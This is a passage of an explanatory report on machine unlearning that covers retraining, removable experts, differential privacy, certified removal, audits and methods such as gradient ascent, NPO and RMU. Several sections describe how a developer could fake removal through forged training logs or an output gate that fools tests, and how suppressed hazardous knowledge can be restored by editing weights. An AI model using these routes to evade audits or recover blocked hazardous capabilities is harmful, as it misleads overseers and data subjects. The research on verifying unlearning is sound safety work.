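The promise to deliver "the model we would have had without your data" is also ambiguous. Using a smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X tried two other ways of leaving out the same records. He shortened the batches that had contained them in one run and packed the remaining examples into new batches in the other. Both runs produced different weights from the replay, although all three used the same remaining data. A developer can fairly say that any of these models was trained without the records, but not that it is the only possible result.

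Replay is far from ready for frontier models. The tests used one chip at a time, and the software does not guarantee identical results on different hardware. Abdullah X also started from published models and removed only data he had used to train them further, so anything the models had learned in pretraining stayed. The developer has to keep the log from the start of training, so replay can't help with an existing model that lacks one. The log's list of examples may also contain personal information if the labels identify people.

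### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, confines each dataset to a part of the model that the developer can remove. It is a mixture of experts, a common design in which a router sends each token to a few of several smaller networks, called experts. Developers usually train the experts together, so every dataset can influence all of them.

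Shi and colleagues trained the experts separately. They began with the 7-billion-weight model that took three days to train on public text alone. For each of seven other datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, they copied the public model's expert networks and trained the copy on that dataset for 50 billion tokens. They kept the rest of the model fixed, so all the new experts were trained to work with the same parts, which made them easier to combine later. Each expert also learned its own row of numbers in the router, and those numbers determine when the router selects that expert.

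To remove a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and its row. No other part of the model changed in response to that dataset, so no retraining is necessary. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks barely changed.

An optional step in their method weakens the guarantee. To improve the router, they trained all its rows together on public documents resembling the private datasets. They chose these documents with the help of classifiers trained on the private data, so the adjusted rows could carry a slight influence from a dataset even after the developer deletes its expert. Without this step, the model's average score on 31 tasks was only slightly lower, at 51.3 instead of 52.4.

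Keeping the datasets apart limits how much the model learns from combining them. In a smaller comparison using four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice as much computing power as FlexOlmo, and 46.3 with the same amount.

This design suits a publisher withdrawing its whole archive better than a person withdrawing one record. To remove a single news article, the developer would have to retrain the news expert on the remaining articles. That retraining would use 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the text used to train the public model. If the article also appeared in the public text, the developer would have to retrain the public model and then every expert built on it.

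### Waiting for the next model

Developers can reduce the computing that all these methods require by handling requests in batches. Rewinding separately for each of 20 random requests would take about as much computing as ten full training runs, but rewinding once for the whole batch would take slightly less than one. With 20 shards, batching the same requests would mean retraining 12.8 models on average instead of 20.

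The cheapest time to remove records is when the developer is about to train a new model anyway, because it can leave them out of the new training set and the main extra cost is finding them. Frontier companies replace their models quickly enough to make this realistic. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

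A new model doesn't always involve new pretraining, though. Developers may release several models based on the same pretrained weights, and a record used in that pretraining has influenced all of them. Denain and Wu accounted for this in their cost estimates to avoid counting the same run twice. A developer relying on the next model should promise something specific, such as "we have deleted your records from our training data, and the next model we pretrain from scratch will not use them".

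Until then, the records still influence the old model. This may be acceptable to someone who mainly cares about future use of their data. It is less acceptable for hazardous knowledge, since the developer would have to rely on suppression for as long as the old model stayed in use.

### What a retrained model can still produce

A model can sometimes reproduce a document it never trained on. Shi and colleagues took the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from FlexOlmo's mathematics dataset and asked the public model, which had not trained on them, to continue each one. For 0.1% of the documents, at least one of ten attempts closely matched the original, apparently because the opening made the rest easy to predict. With the mathematics expert included, FlexOlmo matched 0.7%. Removing the expert would therefore prevent most of the matches but probably not all.

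As the Mickey Mouse example showed, removing training data doesn't guarantee anything about a model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* also points out that a retrained model could still produce a removed phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. This isn't very worrying, since a number that comes up by chance doesn't tell anyone whose it is.

Retraining guarantees that the new model wasn't trained on the data the developer deleted, but deciding what to delete is a harder problem. In the paper's Spiderman example, a developer might delete every copyrighted image of the character, then photographs of people in costume, then comic books, spiders and everything red and blue. The model would then have lost a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

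Some knowledge would remain even if a developer retrained the model without a short list of examples. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, researchers trained models only on the results of individual coin flips, and the models could then say whether the coin was biased. No single flip reveals the bias, and deleting one would hardly change the models' conclusion. In another experiment, models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition and work backwards from an output to the input.

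Susan's medical record may resemble one of those coin flips, since a model can still guess at her health from other patients' records. After retraining, the developer can honestly tell her "we did not use your records to train this model", if it also explains how it searched for copies. But it can't promise that the model will never guess her diagnosis.

A developer removing hazardous knowledge faces the same limit. It would need to test what the retrained model can do, because deleting the documents doesn't rule out a dangerous capability.

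## Mathematical guarantees and outside verification

Retraining a model without a record removes that record's influence completely, but the developer has to pay for another training run after the request arrives. With differential privacy, the developer trains the model from the start so that no single record can influence it much, and proves a limit on that influence. If someone later asks for erasure, the developer can answer that the model would have been almost the same without their record.

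### How differential privacy works

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Because training is partly random, each possible model has some probability of being the result, and differential privacy limits how much one record can change those probabilities. Let M be the training procedure, D the dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

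Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the record can make any outcome. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break this limit. If both were zero, the record would make no difference at all.

With ε = 2, and leaving δ aside, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the training data included Susan's medical record, or odds of 1 to 1. Studying the model can raise those odds to at most 7.4 to 1, or 88%. An investigator who started at 1% could reach at most 7%. The limit holds for every possible test, including those not yet invented.

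The limit weakens quickly if one person contributed several records. Each record removed contributes a factor of 7.4, so removing five gives a combined factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

| Records from one person | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 3 | 403 | 99.8% | 80% |
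| 5 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

A factor of 22,000 doesn't mean that anyone can actually detect Susan's records, only that the guarantee no longer rules it out.

To get such a guarantee, developers usually change the basic training step in two ways. They compute a separate gradient for each example and shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so no example can change the weights very much. They then add random noise to the sum of the gradients, which makes it hard to tell whether any one example contributed.

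### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model trained entirely with differential privacy. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's Gemma 2. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Each training step averaged about 518,000 sequences, so that the noise would be small compared with what the sequences had in common. Each step used 530 million tokens, about 16 times as many as a training step for the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 379 times as many weights.

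The team tested for extraction by prompting the model with 50-token excerpts from about a million training passages. It found no memorised text, even when it counted outputs that differed slightly from the original. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

The cost was a much less capable model. The table gives scores, in per cent, on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
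|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In their post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe.

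VaultGemma's largest proportional loss was on trivia, probably because the training method cannot distinguish a private fact from an obscure public one and so suppresses both. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in longer answers. On science topics, on average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's.

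That paper, from September 2026, still used VaultGemma as its example of a private model. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists no posts about a successor up to October 2026.

### Single records and widespread knowledge

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence, which may be much less than a person's data or even one document. A letter of 5,000 tokens takes up at least five sequences, so the factor for the whole letter is at least about 22,000. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so seven copies of a short page would give a factor of 1.2 million.

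Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when developers know which data belongs to whom. A company training on its customers' emails could do this, but text collected from the web rarely comes with that information.

Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. The model is useful only because it can still learn from repeated information, such as thousands of pages about chemistry. For the same reason, differential privacy does little for a developer who wants a model without hazardous knowledge. It might keep out a recipe that appears in a single short document, but not one that a model can piece together from many textbooks.

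Developers can't apply differential privacy to pretraining data after the model has trained on it. Some apply it only during fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Even if the developer used differential privacy from the start, it should not tell Susan that her data is gone, because the model did train on it. The developer could say "our training method limits how much any short passage can affect the model", and give the values of ε and δ.

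### Certified removal

Certified removal uses the same kind of limit for a model that has already trained on the unwanted data. Let A be the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure and F the forget set. Removal is certified if, for every F and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D without F) in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The left side describes the unlearned model and the right side a model retrained without F. The limit covers the whole forget set at once, so if F contains all five of Susan's records and ε is 2, the factor stays at 7.4.

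In the one-weight model, for example, retraining on the 2 alone gives a weight of 1. Suppose an unlearning method gives a slightly different weight, and the developer can prove that it is always within 0.1 of the retrained weight. The developer then adds random noise with an average size of 0.05 to the weight, and would do the same after retraining. With Laplace noise, no outcome is more than e^(0.1/0.05) = e² times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the reverse, so ε is 2.

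The hard part is proving that the error never exceeds 0.1. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), which introduced the definition, proved this for linear classifiers. Their loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so mathematicians can work out roughly where retraining would end. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and a small change early in training can lead to a different one. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) notes that only a handful of certified methods work without convexity. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, nearly all the methods with proofs were for models that sort things into categories, and they do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

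Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit that can show a claimed ε is too low. In each run, they trained a model on a random half of some candidate batches, applied the unlearning method to that half, and tried to identify it from the final model. Frequent success means ε must be large. On image and Shakespeare data, the audit results did not contradict the certified methods' guarantees. For methods without proofs, they often showed that ε was above 50, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10²¹.

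An audit like this can disprove a guarantee but not confirm it, since a better test might find a violation that this one missed. It also requires repeating the training and unlearning many times, which is realistic for a small model but not for a frontier one.

### Why the weights can't prove removal

Differential privacy and certified removal are properties of a procedure, so Susan has to trust that the developer followed it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that inspecting the finished weights cannot prove removal, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

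This happens because training averages over batches. In the one-weight model, a batch containing 4 and 2 has an average of 3, so it moves the weight from 0 to 1.5, halfway to 3. A batch containing 3 and 3 does the same. Someone who finds a weight of 1.5 can't tell whether the developer used the 4.

Thudi and colleagues call such a substitution forging. They prove that, for data from the same source, large enough batches make forging possible to any chosen precision, because the averages of large batches are more alike. They also tested forging on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For a training step that used a particular image, they searched at random for batches without that image that would have nearly the same effect. With large batches, the resulting weights were about 10⁻⁶ from the originals.

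If unlearning is defined by the weights alone, a developer could leave its model unchanged, name a dataset without Susan's record that would have produced the same weights, and declare the record unlearned. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make checkable claims only about the procedure it used.

A model's weights can still provide evidence against a claim that data was removed. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that an adversary can tell unlearned models from models retrained without the data. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made a 7-billion-weight Llama model unlearn the answer to one question, then tried to pick out that question from five candidates. They succeeded 99% of the time using the weights, but did little better than the 20% expected from guessing when they used only the model's outputs.

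These traces are themselves a privacy risk because they can reveal whose data the developer tried to remove. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes leaving a clear signal for auditors with internal access while hiding it from ordinary users.

### What membership inference can show

The simplest tests for whether a record was in the training set measure how well the model predicts the record's text. Better tests compare this with how well a reference model that was not trained on the record predicts it, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

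For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well one of the strongest methods could identify training records. They measured how often it ranked a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. When models made one pass through their data, as is common in large training runs, the score stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model made two passes through half as much data.

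In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer had published the data and its exact order. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The published model was an almost perfect reference model because it had trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

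Even with this reference, their main test caught only 3.8% of documents inserted once when they allowed it to wrongly flag 1% of documents that weren't inserted. If Susan had thought there was a 50% chance that the model had trained on her record, a clean result should therefore lower her estimate only to 49.3%.

Most positive results can also be false alarms. If one in a hundred candidate documents were in the training data, only about 4% of the flagged documents would have been there. False alarms happen partly because training on a document also makes similar documents easier to predict. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted became more predictable, and this increase was larger than the additional increase from inserting a paper.

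Refining the scoring and setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised the share of documents detected to 31.4%. Differential privacy with ε = 2 would guarantee that no test could detect more than about 7.4% at the same false-alarm rate.

Repetition makes detection much easier. The test caught most papers once Banaei and colleagues had inserted them between four and eight times. A collection is also easier to test than a single document. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. But this requires similar documents that the model did not train on and a reference model very close to the one being tested. If their only reference model were the published checkpoint from before the training stage, they would need 87 pairs.

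Outsiders can't create such conditions for a commercial model, because they don't know its training data and can't afford to retrain it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that nobody can establish how often a test would wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a particular text. They suggest preparing evidence in advance. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it, then compare the probability the model assigns to that number with those it assigns to the other possible numbers, of which there are about a billion. The number would rank among the top 10,000 by chance at most once in 100,000 times.

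If the number still ranks that high in a model that the developer says it retrained without the article, either the claim is false or the developer missed a copy. A low rank would not show that the developer had kept its promise, since models don't retain most of the text that appears only once in their training data.

### When the developer controls the answers

Outsiders usually see only a model's outputs, which a dishonest developer can change without touching the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, demonstrated this with image classifiers. They left the model unchanged and added a gate that recognised the images in a removal request and returned the kind of answers the model gives for unfamiliar images. Output-based tests classified this suppression as unlearning about 98% of the time.

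Their alternative compares the internal activity of the original and unlearned models, and it gave the correct result for individual records in 94.9% of cases. But the auditor has to run both models and trust that the developer has handed over the one it actually uses.

A badly designed test can also fail an honest developer. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, explains that tests for any difference from a retrained model can fail another safely retrained model, for example because it used a different batch size. Ribero's team instead tested whether an unlearned model was closer to a retrained model or to the original. The safely retrained models passed, but only one of the approximate unlearning methods did, though the team used simplified versions of those methods. Nachez, in ActuIA's *Machine unlearning*, reports that the team has not yet validated the test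 on large language models.

The comparison requires a model retrained without the data. A developer that had that model could use it instead of the unlearned one, so the test is better for judging an unlearning method on small models than for checking each request.

### Training logs and audits

If an auditor can't settle the matter from the weights and outputs, they can examine the training process. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer logs the training settings, the checkpoints and the batches used between them. The auditor repeats some of the training between checkpoints and checks that each repeated stretch leads to the next recorded checkpoint.

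The scheme was designed to stop thieves from claiming a stolen model as their own. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent a whole training history. But a developer pretending to have removed Susan's record already has a genuine history and needs to forge only the steps that used the record. In a run of 450,000 steps, like K2-Horizon's, that could be one step. An auditor who repeated 4,500 randomly chosen steps would have a 1% chance of including it.

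If the auditor does check that step, they will probably detect the forgery. Rounding makes the weights differ slightly when a step is repeated on different hardware, so the auditor has to tolerate small errors. Thudi and colleagues' attack relies on this tolerance. But Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding errors and found that existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. They suspect that finding valid data for a perfect forgery may be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

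An auditor with the original hardware and software could set the allowed error to zero, because Abdullah X showed that training can be repeated exactly, at least at the small scale he tested.

Cryptography could spare the auditor from repeating the steps. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The system includes defences against two known forging methods. Such a proof has to cover where the data came from as well as the arithmetic because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, a developer could choose substitute data and then compute with it correctly.

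Few users could check any of this themselves, so Thudi and colleagues suggest a regulator could do it for them. An auditor with full access could search the training data for Susan's records, check the log and confirm that the model in use matches the final checkpoint. The developer could then tell her, "An independent auditor found none of the records you identified in the data for this training run."

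To search for the records, though, the auditor needs to know what they contain. Someone would have to keep a copy after Susan asked for the records to be erased, or at least keep a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. A fingerprint reveals less about her, but an ordinary one finds only exact matches.

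## How unlearning methods alter a trained model

An audit like this is useful only if the developer has retrained the model. Many developers who receive a request have a finished model, no complete log and no budget for another training run. They can still try approximate unlearning, which means training the model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Because the forget set is small, this takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in pretraining.

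Many unlearning methods build on gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) or representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Each uses a different loss function, so the extra training optimises the model for something different. Researchers who examined the internals of the resulting models mostly found that the knowledge was still there and that something else in the model was suppressing it.

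### Gradient ascent

A language model's ordinary training loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Because gradient ascent flips the sign of each training step, it minimises

L = log P(y | x)

averaged over the forget set. Here x is a prompt, such as "What is Susan's phone number?", and y is the answer that the developer wants the model to stop giving.

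But log P has no lowest value. Cutting P from 10% to 1% lowers log P by 2.3, and so does cutting P from 0.001% to 0.0001%, although no user would notice the second change.

Gradient ascent takes larger steps as the token it is suppressing becomes less likely. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. An ordinary training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. At 99% that factor is only 0.01, so training slows down as the model learns. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion, so the factor rises to 0.99 when the probability falls to 1%.

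The same weights also produce the rest of the model's language, so a developer who runs gradient ascent for too long ruins the model. Stopping early helps. Another remedy, called gradient difference, adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

L = log P(forget) − log P(retain)

Minimising this makes the unwanted answers less likely and the answers worth keeping more likely.

### Negative preference optimisation

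NPO changes the loss so that the steps shrink as unlearning proceeds. Researchers adapted it from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO uses only rejected answers, and the forget set supplies them. Its loss is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

averaged over the forget set. P is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer, P₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As P falls towards zero, this loss approaches zero and can go no lower.

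An NPO step points in the same direction as a gradient ascent step on the same answer, but its size is multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is P/P₀. With β = 0.1, the multiplier falls as r decreases.

| Unwanted answer's probability, relative to the original | Size of an NPO step, relative to gradient ascent |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change yet) | 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 48% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 18% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.2% |

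Ratios this extreme can arise because answers contain many tokens. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the whole answer becomes 10²⁰ times less likely. By then NPO has almost stopped updating the weights in response to that answer, while gradient ascent is still updating them at full strength.

NPO's early steps are still about as large as those of gradient ascent, so it can also do serious damage. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) omits NPO from its results on TOFU, a test that uses invented author biographies, because the model tended to collapse.

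### Representation misdirection

RMU acts on the model's internal state and ignores its answers. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, adds something to it and passes it on, and this list is the internal state. RMU minimises

L = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the internal state at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's state at that layer for the same text, and the double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. The developer picks u, a random direction, once at the start and keeps it throughout. The number c sets how far to go in that direction, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

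The forget term is the squared distance between the model's state for hazardous text and a meaningless target, which is the same for all such text. If the state had only two numbers, and the original model's state for a passage about viruses were (3, 1), a target of (0, 20) would give a forget term of 3² + 19² = 370. Training lowers this term by moving the state towards the target, so the later layers receive a state that no longer describes the passage. The retain term starts at zero and grows if the state for harmless text moves away from its original value.

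The team that created WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, introduced RMU alongside it in 2024. Other researchers then examined one of the team's models, a 7-billion-weight version of Zephyr trained with RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity text. When they asked about drug resistance in influenza, the original Zephyr named a mutation, while the RMU version wrote "The" and a long run of blank lines. On such prompts, the RMU version's activations resembled the original's in the early layers, then suddenly became much larger at the layer RMU had targeted.

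The researchers estimated the direction of this noise by comparing the two models' average states on a handful of hazardous prompts. They then prevented the RMU model from adding anything to its state in that direction, which required no further training. The model wrote fluently again and regained about 71% of the score it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on cybersecurity. If RMU had cut a score from 60% to 30%, a 71% recovery would bring it back to about 51%.

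Much of RMU's effect therefore came from noise added on top of knowledge the model still had. But some of the effect remained after the repair. When the researchers asked the influenza question again, the model replied fluently but falsely that no such mutation was known. They suggested that RMU had redirected neurons that used to contribute biology facts, so that they now produced noise instead. Their early attempts to confirm this were inconclusive.

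The repair requires access to the weights, so anyone could attempt it on an open-weight model. RMU's designers mainly had in mind a company that keeps its weights private and applies RMU after customers have fine-tuned the model. They acknowledged that someone with the weights could get around RMU.

### Neurons that cancel the answer

A model could stop giving an answer because the parts that produced it have weakened, or because other parts now push against it. Yang and colleagues distinguished the two by measuring how much each neuron contributes to an answer:

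influence = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's value, and ∂P/∂h is how quickly the answer's probability rises as that value increases. If a neuron has a value of 2 and each extra unit would raise the probability by 0.1, its influence is 2 × 0.1 = +0.2. A neuron with a negative influence makes the answer less likely.

Suppose a model's neurons have a total influence of +0.6 on the answer "Susan lives in Philadelphia". Unlearning could reduce that influence to zero, or it could leave it intact and add an influence of −0.6 elsewhere. A user would see the same result either way.

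The researchers used five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to make a Llama model with 3 billion weights unlearn facts about celebrities. In most cases, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. The researchers call the neurons responsible for this growth "spurious unlearning neurons". These neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so the model may have stopped connecting a celebrity's name with a fact it still held.

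Suppression can also go too far. Yang and colleagues examined what the model would have answered if processing had stopped at each layer. After unlearning with gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers, compared with 50% for a model that had no knowledge of the fact. An investigator could exploit this by looking for the answer the model avoids most strongly.

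The researchers modified gradient difference to penalize any growth in negative influence, so that knowledge was less likely to be hidden in the model. Positive influence then fell throughout the model, and the correct answer scored higher about half the time, as it should.

This measure of influence is indirect because it estimates the effect of a tiny change in each neuron and doesn't locate the stored fact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training two-layer networks small enough to interpret directly. The networks learned to recognise logical rules, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Some of their neurons visibly detect a rule, and others suppress false alarms.

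The researchers then used gradient ascent to make each network stop recognising one rule while still recognising the rest. This barely changed the pattern of weights that encoded the rule. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means unrelated patterns, the average difference between the neurons' weights before and after was 0.000 for the neurons that detect rules and 0.002 for those that suppress false alarms.

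For comparison, a new network was trained to imitate the original using only data without the unwanted rule. Its weights differed from the original's by about 1. Not all of that difference necessarily comes from the rule's absence, since a new network may also arrange the remaining rules differently. But unlike the network altered by gradient ascent, the new network had never received examples of the rule.

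### A study of 23 unlearned models

The broadest look inside unlearned models so far is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap studied publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the test, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge.

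According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing, when the test asked them to choose A, B, C or D, as it normally does. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

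This result alone doesn't prove that the 14 models kept the knowledge. Correct answers often sound more plausible than wrong ones, so a model never trained on hacking material would also rank some correct answers first. Testing such a model would show how many.

Shone and Dunlap's experiments on individual neurons are more persuasive. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring a few dozen to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers the top answers again. Those neurons are more likely to have been blocking several answers than storing them all, because a single fact usually depends on many neurons, according to Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong.

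The study found that the models hid knowledge in two main ways:

- **A trigger.** Cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that disrupts the model's later calculations, much like the noise in RMU models. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way.
- **A block near the output.** The model seems to work out the answer partway through its layers, and the last layers then push it down. Gradient ascent, NPO, a variant called SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning, all did this. They greatly strengthened a group of neurons that are active on every kind of text, typically by 3 to 50 times and in TAR by hundreds.

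The nine models that did not rank most of the correct answers first may still contain the knowledge, because hiding it can also lower the ranking of correct answers. Models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked the correct answer first only 32% to 47% of the time. Unlearning had shifted these models' internal states in a single direction on cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. Some of the nine models may have lost the knowledge, but low rankings alone are not enough to show this.

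Anthropic reports a similar result from a separate project, in which an unlearning technique applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning could restore it.

After using one of these methods, a developer can say that it has trained the model not to answer questions on a topic, and publish the test results. To claim that the model no longer knows the topic, the developer would also need evidence from inside the model. Likewise, the developer could tell Susan that it has made the model less likely to give out her phone number, but not that it has deleted the number from the weights.

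### Damage to other knowledge

Unlearning often damages knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Yang and colleagues tested their models on other facts from the same celebrity test, where guessing scores about 33%, and on five general tests of language and reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models with 3 billion weights each.

| Method | Llama 3.2, other facts | Llama 3.2, general tests | Qwen 2.5, other facts | Qwen 2.5, general tests |
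|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.2 | 57.4 | 74.8 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 54.0 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 59.5 | 72.6 | 56.7 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 50.0 |

After gradient ascent, Qwen did barely better than guessing on facts it was not meant to forget. Yet its general score fell by only two points. Even that drop could be chance, since the researchers used 500 questions from each test. A developer who checked only the general tests would have concluded that unlearning did almost no harm.

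In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage that standard tests miss. They generated harmless questions that the original model could answer, some closely related to the unlearned content and others less so. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of these questions. The researchers were deliberately searching for weak spots, so this figure doesn't measure how much of its harmless knowledge the model lost overall, but it shows that a model can have large gaps even when its standard scores look normal. For instance, a model that has unlearned information about dangerous viruses might fail to tell a nurse how an ordinary infection spreads.

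One reason for such damage is that unrelated facts share neurons. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely both when the model is naming John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is naming the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who disabled the neuron to remove hacking knowledge could make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible.

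Choosing more carefully what to disable doesn't necessarily solve this. Other researchers tried to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models by adjusting individual features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable topics. Switching the biology features off had little effect, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. Doing this to a single feature could suppress some answers with few side effects, but using several at once did at least as much unwanted damage as RMU.

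A model that has lost a fact may also make up a replacement. When Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, according to 凤凰网. If the missing fact were Susan's diagnosis, the model might name a different illness, and a user could not tell that it was wrong.

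## Testing unlearning by asking questions

Looking inside a model takes expertise and access to its weights, so developers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the content they wanted to remove. Researchers mostly use two sets of questions. TOFU simulates an erasure request like Susan's, and WMDP is a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge.

### TOFU and forget quality

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. These authors don't exist, so no model can have read about them in pretraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). They can also make a reference model that was never trained on those authors by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the remaining ones, which takes little compute.

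The main measurement is the truth ratio:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

Each probability is averaged per token so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The right answer to one question is that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer is that she mainly writes romance. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.4, R is 0.5. A model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones has an R of about 1. Maini and colleagues reword the right answer because fine-tuning makes its exact wording unusually probable.

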